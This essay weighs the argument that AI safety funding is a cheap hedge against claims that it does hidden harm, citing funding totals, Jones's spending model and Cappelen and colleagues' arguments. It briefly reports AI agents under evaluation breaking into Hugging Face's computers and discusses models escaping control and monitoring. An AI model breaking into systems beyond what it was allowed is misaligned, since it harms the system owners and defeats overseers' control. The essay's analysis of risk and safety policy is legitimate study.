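# The Hidden Costs of AI Safety Investment

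## What safety work is and why it is called a cheap hedge

AI safety work is research, testing, policy work and advocacy meant to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes a very large catastrophe, such as a plague that someone engineers with an AI system's help, or a highly capable system that escapes its operators' control and acts against them. Nobody knows how likely such events are. Some researchers think disaster is close to certain on the present course and others think the idea is fanciful, but a good deal of money now goes into prevention.

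The usual argument for spending money on safety work is that it might save everything if the danger is real, and would lose the world only a modest sum if it is not. This is called the cheap-hedge argument, after the financial term for a small side bet that pays off when the main bet goes wrong. Critics answer that safety work can itself do harm, and some of them think it does more harm than good. Others doubt that anyone can know, because the work can have both good and bad effects, which depend on how companies, governments and the public react.

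### Who does the work and who pays for it

Technical research is the largest part of safety work. It includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs) and methods for training models to behave as intended and limiting the damage a misbehaving model could do. Testers check models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Policy staff draft laws and standards, and advocates campaign for them or for a halt to AI development.

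All this work counts as safety work because it aims to lower the risk, whether or not it succeeds. A definition that required success would settle the dispute with the critics in advance. But defining the work by its aim makes it unclear what to include. A company may put the people who stop a chatbot from insulting customers in the same department as the people who study whether it deceives its trainers, and a count of both groups is much larger than a count of the second alone.

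On a fairly strict count, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other areas. The counts come from team pages and educated guesses, and they probably miss people inside AI companies who work on safety part-time, but the order of magnitude is likely right. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

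Many of the people outside the companies work at nonprofits, and one funder dominates. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the philanthropy committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (trying to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend). Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, stands to receive more than $70 million over two years. Some groups have several donors. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, for example, listed Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing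 Fund among its backers in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

The foundation that holds a large stake in OpenAI has also entered the field. Under model safety, OpenAI lists independent testing, stronger industry standards and foundational research. Known philanthropic spending on AI safety, including the foundation's, comes to roughly half a billion dollars in 2025 and about $1.8 billion in 2026 if all donors spend what they expect to. These totals include some dollars twice, since funders give through one another, and leave out spending by governments and the AI companies' own safety teams.

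Spending on AI development is far larger. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have told investors to expect a combined $720–740 billion in capital spending in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $2 billion a day, which is more than philanthropists give to AI safety in a year.

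The ratio for 2026 is about one dollar to four hundred. This overstates the contrast somewhat, because the four companies' capital spending also covers warehouses and ordinary servers, and the safety figure omits work inside the companies. If true safety spending were five times the philanthropic total and only half the capital spending were for AI, the ratio would still be about one to forty.

Funding for AI safety is growing quickly, however, and much of it comes from the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's main donors, hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash in AI companies' value would also shrink the safety budget. A boom would increase it. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that share sales by Anthropic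 and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this might mean around $40 billion of giving a year across all causes. A twentieth of that would exceed everything philanthropists expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. Any harm that safety work does will presumably grow with its funding.

### The payoff table

Berger also gave Smith a short version of the cheap-hedge argument, recalling how his colleagues had justified their interest in AI about ten years ago: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". The reasoning can be shown in a table, where *C* is the cost of a safety programme and *L* is the loss in a catastrophe, both in dollars. "The danger is real" means that the catastrophe will happen unless someone prevents it.

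| | The danger is real | The danger is unreal |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety work funded** | Lose *C*, and perhaps avoid losing *L* | Lose *C* |
| **Safety work not funded** | Lose *L* | Lose nothing |

Funding is a mistake in the right-hand column, but it costs only *C*, whereas refusing to fund in the left-hand column gives up a chance of saving *L*. If *L* is thousands or millions of times larger than *C*, funding is the better choice even for someone who thinks the right-hand column is much more likely.

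How much larger must *L* be? Take a 1% chance of catastrophe and a programme that removes a tenth of it, so that the chance falls from 1% to 0.9%. The programme has bought 0.1 percentage points of risk, where one percentage point is a change of 0.01 in the probability of catastrophe. Its expected benefit is 0.001 × *L*, and it pays for itself when

0.001 × *L* > *C*, which is to say when *L* > 1,000 × *C*.

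If the $1.8 billion that donors expect to spend in 2026 lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the programme breaks even when the catastrophe would cost $1.8 trillion. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so $1.8 trillion is equivalent to 180,000 deaths. The Stanford economist Jones (2025) uses the same value of life in his model of optimal spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* A catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States, roughly 340 million people, would cost $3.4 quadrillion. The programme's expected benefit would then be $3.4 trillion, almost 1,900 times its budget.

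The tenth in this example is invented, since nobody has measured what share of the risk a year of safety work removes. But with the same budget and the same $3.4 quadrillion at stake, the programme would still be worth its cost if it removed only one part in 10,000 of the 1% risk. The argument requires only that safety work reduce the risk slightly, so doubts about whether the research works rarely change its supporters' minds much.

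### The resemblance to Pascal's wager

The table has the same form as Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a person should believe in God even if God probably does not exist, because belief requires a finite sacrifice and the possible reward is infinite. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben applies this reasoning to the decision whether to create general AI at all, rather than whether to fund safety. He adds that a danger must be plausible before it enters the calculation, which excludes fears such as a particle collider swallowing the Earth. Once a danger meets that threshold, an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain.

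Leben then shows that the argument is easy to reverse. Humanity might also die out *because* it failed to build advanced AI that it needed to survive some other threat. If that is plausible too, there is an infinite loss on each side. Leben takes the two losses to cancel, so he decides the question on AI's ordinary benefits alone and favours building it.

The cheap-hedge argument has the same structure as Pascal's wager, but it doesn't need infinite stakes or tiny probabilities. The worked example used a 1% risk and a finite loss, and Jones writes that many experts put the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade at 0.3% or more. People buy insurance against risks of this size. Because the stakes are finite, the hedge is not worth buying above some price, whereas Pascal's bettor should pay any finite price. Catastrophes on opposite sides also no longer cancel automatically,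 so someone has to estimate both and subtract one from the other.

An individual's decision does involve small probabilities. If the 0.1 percentage point reduction in the example is divided equally among 1,100 workers, each accounts for a reduction of about one in a million. A donor or researcher choosing a single project is therefore closer to Pascal's position than the field as a whole is, and the usual objections to acting on small probabilities apply more strongly to that choice.

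### What the table leaves out

The table makes two assumptions without stating them.

One is that the only cost is money, entered as a budget, *C*. Yet money does not seem to be what the field lacks most at the moment. Coefficient Giving names its own staff's time as the main limit on its impact, and says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, putting an able researcher on a poor project means losing the better project they would otherwise have done, and no budget records that loss. A budget also leaves out the attention of legislators, who will listen to a limited number of warnings.

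The other assumption is that safety work never raises the risk. In the table, a funded programme at worst has no effect. The comparison with insurance is misleading here, because a home insurance policy pays out after a fire and, carelessness and arson aside, doesn't change the chance of one. Safety work is meant to change the probability of catastrophe, and something that can lower a probability may also be able to raise it.

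Harms of either kind are hidden costs: harms caused by safety work that do not appear in its budget. To allow for them, let *b* be the amount by which a programme lowers the probability of catastrophe and *h* the amount by which it raises it. The programme's value is then

(*b* − *h*) × *L* − *C*.

The term in brackets is the **net effect**, the change in catastrophic risk after subtracting the harms of a piece of safety work from its benefits. If the earlier programme, which removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, also adds 0.02 by some other route, the net benefit is 0.08 points and the programme is still an excellent buy. If it adds 0.12 instead, risk rises by 0.02 points. With $3.4 quadrillion at stake, that is an expected harm of $680 billion, while the programme's accounts show only the $1.8 billion spent.

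Supporters of the cheap hedge argue that the budget is negligible compared with an enormous *L*, but an enormous *L* also multiplies any harm the programme does. When the stakes are that high, the case for the programme depends almost entirely on whether *b* is larger than *h*, and its low cost hardly matters.

Both *b* and *h* have to be measured against a **counterfactual**, meaning what would have happened without the work. If a safety team publishes a training method that also makes models more useful, and a commercial laboratory would have found it three months later anyway, the harm is three months of acceleration rather than everything later done with the method. Benefits have to be adjusted in the same way. When Smith asked whether safety organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropic funding, Berger answered that this specific infrastructure clearly would not. He is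 in a good position to know, but he also runs the fund that paid for it. Even if he is right, we would still need to know what Redwood's researchers would have done instead, and whether an AI company or a government would have hired them for similar work.

A last idea, **differential progress**, lets supporters accept that safety work does some harm and still argue for it. It means advancing safety faster than the dangerous capabilities it must contain, where capabilities are what AI systems can do, whether or not they do it safely. A project that brings a dangerous ability forward by one month and the safeguard against it forward by six narrows the gap between them by five months. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) gives a practical example. The company, which develops AI models, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. It wants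 them to study, among other questions, whether training can improve a model's defensive skills in computer security, such as detecting intrusions, while barely improving its skill at attack. The company presents this as a hypothesis. If the two skills improve together, a safety project may advance both equally and leave the gap unchanged. Even a narrower gap does not guarantee a lower risk, since legislators or other researchers may have needed the month that was lost.

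The alleged hidden costs come down to five questions about *h*:

- Does research done for safety speed up capabilities, as critics say of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly and so also makes it a better product?
- Does safety work make risky systems acceptable, either because people take more risk once an activity seems safer or because companies present ordinary products as progress in safety?
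- Does it tie scarce researchers to the wrong problems?
- Does it provoke political opposition, of the kind that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, voiced when he argued, as Fortune (2025) reported, that public distrust of AI is manufactured?
- Can warnings about dangerous AI, and tests for it, help to bring about the failures they describe?

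## The case that safety work is a cheap hedge

People who defend the hedge usually begin by saying how little anyone has to believe in order to accept it. The philosopher Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, offers four premises and asks those who disagree to say which one they reject:

1. Humanity will sooner or later build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
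2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if AI improves smoothly, with no sudden jumps, people could credibly lose control of their future bit by bit.
4. Society should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind, and a 1% chance within a decade of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to count as one.

He concludes that AI risk "warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures", and leaves open what the measures should be.

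The argument assumes less than it seems to, which makes it stronger. The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, and the chance of catastrophe may be much lower. Someone who gives superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, faces a risk of 0.1%. In an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell called anything from about 0.1% to 5% a reasonable estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe this century, from AI or any other source, and admitted that he had more or less made the numbers up. He thinks rough numbers are good enough. He trusts that any given nuclear reactor has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing disastrously in his lifetime, but he would still want safety engineers at one near his home. He also spreads his confidence over several ways of estimating the risk, so an objection to one of them, such as deferring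 to experts, doesn't affect the others.

### Is safety research tractable or neglected?

fergusq, an AI researcher who posts under that name, answered Chappell by rejecting both the odds and the conclusion. On the odds, fergusq put the chance of superintelligence in any one decade far below 1%, because language models cannot work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. A year of fast progress has made that position harder to hold. David Mathers, who works on AI forecasting, replied with a rough sum. Suppose there is a 25% chance of human-level AI in the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% a decade, and a sceptic who cuts the figure fivefold for the coming decade is still left with 0.5%.

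The objection to the conclusion is more troublesome, because fergusq holds that it would stand even if the odds were 1%. Effective altruists, who try to find the causes where money does the most good, commonly judge a cause by its importance, its tractability (whether effort makes any difference) and its neglectedness (whether few others are working on it). fergusq thinks AI safety isn't neglected, because companies, governments and universities already take the risk seriously and spend heavily on it. fergusq also thinks it isn't tractable, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist yet, so most safety research goes into side issues and has no measurable effect on the danger.

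The claim that safety isn't neglected looks weak, because even on assumptions generous to safety, about forty times as much money goes into building AI. On tractability, Chappell answered that he did not know enough about safety research to comment, and he invited others to do so. His reply was candid, but it leaves a gap in the argument, since a precaution that doesn't reduce the risk has no value, however large the possible loss.

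The best defence is that fergusq's claim is itself very confident. In the earlier worked example, a $1.8 billion programme was worth its cost if it removed one part in 10,000 of a 1% risk. A donor who sees only a 1% chance that the field can remove 1% of the risk expects exactly that reduction. Mathers drew a narrower conclusion. He thinks society is right to spend something on the danger, but he isn't sure that donors seeking the single best cause should choose it, and he gives his own money to animal welfare.

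Some estimates of the risk are too low to justify the spending. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. Using the earlier figure of $3.4 quadrillion for the lives of everyone in the United States, eliminating that risk would be worth $340 million. Donors expect to spend five times that amount in 2026 alone. Grilo still favours some investigation and precaution, but does not consider more of it urgent.

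### How low the bar should be

Another philosopher, Price (2024), also proposes one in ten million, as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. *Big bang, low bar* argues from the general rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Airlines run about 100,000 commercial flights a day, and Price assumes about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. The bound is crude because a risk per flight doesn't translate into a risk per decade, and by Price's own rule the acceptable risk of extinction should be far lower than that of a plane crash.

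Price was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Without claiming that the danger is real, he argues that the two sides carry different burdens of proof, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly worrying about one. Emergency rooms examine many healthy people for the same reason, to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is the worse mistake.

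Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against launching, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it nearer one in 100. Price uses the case to answer the complaint that nobody has solid probabilities for AI. Nobody had large statistical trials for the shuttle either, and the managers still had to decide whether to launch.

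The rule is good for deciding what to worry about but less helpful for deciding what to do. Nobody doubted that waiting for warmer weather would make the launch safer, and a needless heart examination does the patient little harm. If a response to AI risk could itself add to the risk, a false alarm may also do serious harm, and the burden of proof is less one-sided.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, argues that people who see no cause for worry should bring very strong evidence, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system behave as its developers intend. He finds that they mostly bring intuitions. He writes that decision theory under this much uncertainty "leads to the precautionary principle", the rule that people should not do something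 potentially disastrous until they have good reason to think it safe. He rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager because the odds of disaster are not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. Bengio later told Fortune (2025) that even a 1% chance would be "not acceptable".

Standard decision theory, however, weighs each outcome by its probability and permits a 1% risk if the benefits are large enough. Jones has calculated what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. The answer is 33% under a common assumption about how much people value extra consumption. If people are more averse to risk, it drops to 2% or less, but it climbs back to about 25% if AI also halves death rates. Bengio's precaution is a case for slowing AI development, which is much more expensive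 than a hedge. Applied consistently, the precaution would also require some evidence that a safety programme is safe before anyone funds it.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

Chappell, Price and Bengio all argue for doing something but don't say how much. Jones tries to estimate the amount, starting with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice may be worthwhile. Jones soon moves on from the analogy, because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

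His model has a representative agent, an imaginary person who stands for everyone. The agent has an income *y* during a period of *T* years and divides it between consumption, *c*, and mitigation, *x*, which is spending to reduce the risk. At the end of the period humanity either dies out, with probability δ(*x*), or survives. The agent chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) · β · *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

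Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction that comes from consumption, *V* is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. More mitigation means less to enjoy now and a better chance of living to enjoy the rest. The best division satisfies the first-order condition

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) · β · *V*.

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is how much one more dollar of mitigation lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. If the right side is larger, the agent should move money into mitigation until the two are equal.

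Jones then rewrites the condition in terms of *s*, the share of income that goes to mitigation:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of life).

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He takes a risk of 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000 a person, or about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives

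0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so on this rough estimate the country should spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk. None of this counts future generations.

The full calculation needs a formula for how the risk responds to money. Jones uses

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−α*Nx*).

δ₀ is the risk with no mitigation, φ is the share of it that money can remove, *N* is the number of people spending, and α governs how quickly the spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so even infinite spending leaves a risk of 0.5%. Jones sets α so that one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would take it to 0.625%. The period lasts ten years.

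With these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
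| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| The period lasts 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, as in the row with 12.5%, because the job takes less money.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

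The zeros occur when even the first dollar fails to repay itself. Jones gives an approximate test: spend nothing if

ξ × *T* × *W* < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and *W* is what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, comfortably above one. If mitigation is five times less effective, the product is 0.6 and the best budget is nothing. That is roughly fergusq's position. A starting risk of 0.1%, the bottom of Chappell's range, gives 0.3 and the same answer. So a person can accept Jones's whole framework and still decline to buy the hedge, without holding any very extreme view.

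The baseline also seems to contain an accounting problem. Spending a year's GDP on mitigation costs about $85,000 a person and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. Yet the baseline optimum is to spend more than a year and a half's GDP. The formula appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. Counting all ten years of lost consumption lowers the baseline optimum to zero. With a starting risk of 5%, the median in the expert survey, the corrected optimum is about 8% of GDP. The model can still produce large budgets, but only if the risk is higher or spending is more effective than the baseline assumes.

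### Would moderate harms change the verdict?

Defenders of the hedge argue that the world spends so little on safety that it should spend more even after accounting for hidden costs. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, about 170 times the $1.8 billion that donors expect to give in 2026. In his August 2025 slides, Jones called a lower figure, a third of 1% or $100 billion, straightforward to justify.

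The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) reports an even larger gap (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). It compares Jones's range of 1% to 8% of GDP with global safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024, and finds that spending fell short by a factor of 3,000 to 15,000. Funding has since grown enough that the same range is now about 160 to 830 times the donors' total.

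Mitigation in the model is any sacrifice that lowers the risk, so these ratios don't measure how much more money safety organisations could use. The sacrifice could include growth that a country forgoes by slowing AI down, just as most of the 4% for Covid-19 was lost business. A commenter on the forum post raised a different objection, that charities GiveWell recommends save a life in poor countries for around $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was writing for governments, which use the higher figure for their own citizens. That is fair, but it means a philanthropist can't simply adopt Jones's conclusion.

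The defenders' answer is strongest for the first few billion dollars. On Jones's baseline curve, spending $1.8 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.00002 percentage points, and it would have to lower the risk nearly three times as much to be worth the money. It may well do so, because researchers can usually find cheap and useful projects in a young field, whereas on the curve the first billion is hardly more productive than the hundredth. If the spending does a hundred times better than the curve implies, hidden costs could cancel half the benefit and the money would still be very well spent. Harm of this size acts like a fall in effectiveness, and in Jones's results a large budget is still justified after a large fall in effectiveness.

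The answer fails if the harm exceeds the benefit, and Jones's model can't be used to test whether it does. He assumes that the risk, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises, and his formula preserves this for every value he considers. This assumption rules out hidden costs, so safety spending never raises the risk in any of his 10 million simulations. If more spending did raise the risk, the best budget would be zero, and the gap between $1.8 billion and $310 billion would be no reason to spend more. Even if safety work does good overall, an individual programme may do harm, and an argument about the total budget can't be used to identify it.

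A more recent model allows for one such harm, capability spillover, in which safety work also advances capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, capability research and paying customers. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts it to 51%. Gan then supposes that a regulator must fix the shares before learning how well safety research works. The regulator loses little by committing in advance unless there is capability spillover, which changes the divisions of computing power it can accept.

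Bengio seems to have the same exception in mind. He says society has enough resources for both safety and capability research, and suggests that rival countries could work together on safety, "especially if that research in itself does not increase capabilities".

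## The case that safety work does net harm

Jones's model assumes that safety spending never raises the risk. There are four arguments against this assumption. They are awkward for those who defend safety spending as a cheap hedge, because they imply that a safeguard may leave the world in more danger even if it prevents the accident it was designed to prevent.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. A fall now would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up might kill her, so a bystander who cares about her should refuse.

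They argue that safety measures do for AI what the chalk does for the climber. The argument has four premises:

1. Certain failure: AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful AI is likely to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Comparison: AI is likely to be more powerful at its first failure if people do safety work than if they don't.
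4. Common decency: nobody should do something that they expect to make things go worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues offer this partly as a puzzle, and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They also exempt many ordinary precautions, such as locking a front door, which doesn't help burglars become more dangerous. Nor do they object to giving an antiviral drug to someone whom an AI system is about to infect.

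Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the optimist's objection to the first premise, that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. The first, "bottlenecking", is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as an operator, a regulator or an off switch, which limits how reliable it can be. The second, a "perfection barrier", is that safety requires precision that destruction doesn't, just as hitting a bullseye is much harder than hitting the dartboard. The third, "equilibrium fluctuation", applies if AI itself helps to build the safeguards. Even if its powers to protect and to harm are equal on average, its power to harm will sometimes be greater, and a brief lapse does more damage when the systems are more powerful.

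These reasons make a failure likely in the long run, but not certain. If the chance of disaster stays at 1% a year, the chance of going a thousand years without one is about 1 in 23,000. If it starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance of never having a disaster is about 82%. So the optimist's case needs safeguards that keep improving fast enough, even if they are never perfect. Bottlenecks might stop the improvement early, but the paper has no data on when that would happen.

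The second reply is mitigation, which means limiting the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues think the same three obstacles apply, and add that mitigation can backfire by changing when failures happen. For example, if the damage from a failure grows with the square of the years until it occurs, a failure in year 10 might do 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes year 5 and year 15 equally likely instead, the average date stays the same but the expected damage rises to 125 units.

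Proponents of this argument make a large concession: handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so the higher climb might be safer overall. A good deal of safety work seems closer to handles than to chalk, which only helps her climb. Monitoring, for instance, can stop a model from misbehaving and also cut short the damage if it does. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an AI company working under a regulator's safety limits, also uses a climbing analogy. It assumes that safety knowledge lowers the hazard of every later system, which is at least as plausible as assuming that safety work only helps the climber get higher.

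The last reply, holism, is that safety work should not be judged by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but is obviously right. They answer that with AI nobody can be sure the larger disasters will happen anyway, and that losing the village might alert the town to the danger. They grant that this complicates the calculation.

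### How likely must lasting success be?

A small example shows how much depends on that last point. Suppose that without safety work, AI fails early and kills 100,000 people. With safety work, there is a probability *p* that it never fails, and otherwise it fails later and kills 10 million. If the early failure puts an end to the danger, safety work lowers the expected number of deaths only when

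(1 − *p*) × 10 million < 100,000,

so *p* must be above 99%. If the later disaster were only twice as deadly as the early one, *p* would still have to be above 50%. On these assumptions, Cappelen and colleagues don't need certain failure. Likely failure is enough.

But an injured climber usually stops climbing, whereas an AI company may fix the fault and carry on. Let *r* be the probability that the large disaster follows the small one anyway. The expected deaths without safety work are then 100,000 + *r* × 10 million, and safety work is worth doing when

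*p* > 0.99 − *r*.

| Chance that the large disaster follows anyway (*r*) | Chance of lasting success needed (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | Above 99% |
| 50% | Above 49% |
| 90% | Above 9% |
| 99% | Above 0% |

The argument depends on small disasters reliably stopping AI development. Some people expect society to learn from these failures. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if withholding safety measures is right for one round of development, it is right for every later round too. This reply doesn't help much if each round starts with more capable systems than the last. AI companies keep what they learned before an accident, so withholding safeguards doesn't keep their systems weak.

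Some safety work aims to restrict AI development itself. A reader who had skimmed the paper by Cappelen and colleagues complained that it overlooks the measure many worried people want most, a pause or halt to AI development. The paper's conclusion does mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible policies. Campaigning for such policies is safety work too, so even a sound version of the argument would count only against measures that let development continue.

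### Lost warnings

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that preventing accidents has a "hidden opportunity cost", because it lowers the chance that governments will ban dangerous research. In their "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and companies keep building stronger systems. In 2040, one of these systems gets past the old safeguard and destroys humanity.

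The paper also gives a way to estimate the size of this harm. Humanity can survive in four ways: the science proves too hard, governments impose a ban, powerful AI turns out to have harmless goals, or people manage to detect and disable the dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it fail, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If safety research raises the chance of detecting and disabling dangerous systems from 50% to 60%, the chance of destruction falls to 5%. To cancel that gain, the lost warnings would have to reduce the chance of a ban from 50% to 37.5%. A fall that large is conceivable, but only if accidents are a major route to a ban and safety research prevents a large share of the accidents that could lead to one.

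History offers some support for the idea that an accident can stop or set back a technology. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and the Three Mile Island accident did lasting damage to nuclear power in the United States although it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and no government has banned either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect an accident to lead to a ban only if it is fairly large, AI clearly caused it, and developers couldn't have avoided it with a small adjustment. They concede that a given accident may barely change the chance of a ban, and that preventing it also protects the people it would have harmed.

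The argument makes many people uneasy because it seems to recommend letting people die for the greater good. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they favour causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want safety advocates to prepare to use any accident that does happen to push for a ban, which they call accident leveraging. Someone who knows how to save a city should obviously save it. The choice is harder years earlier, when a researcher is deciding whether to found a field that might prevent small accidents and hide large problems. Even then, researchers can raise the alarm without anyone dying, for example by removing a safeguard in the laboratory and showing what the model does without it.

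Accidents may also do little to change minds. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions that a warning must meet. For example, it must come early enough, people must blame AI for it, and it must turn them against further development rather than towards better defences. According to the essay, it is quite plausible that no such warning will ever come. Covid-19 killed at least 15 million people, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. If AI helped someone to cause a pandemic, investigators might never establish the link, and officials would probably want more AI to help fight it. In a study that *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes, sceptics expected that AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion in damage would raise their estimate of the danger only from 0.10% to 0.25%.

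In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to let the government shut down risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). By mid-September, Congress had little chance left of passing AI safety legislation before the midterm elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots". The senators then disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

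The response has grown since. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December, three serious bills on advanced AI were before Congress, each of which would let the government block dangerous models, and the White House had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. None of the bills is law, and none is a ban. So an incident in which nobody died prompted legislators to act but did not stop the climb. In the terms of the example above, *r* still looks high, which favours safety work. An accident that killed many people might have a much larger effect.

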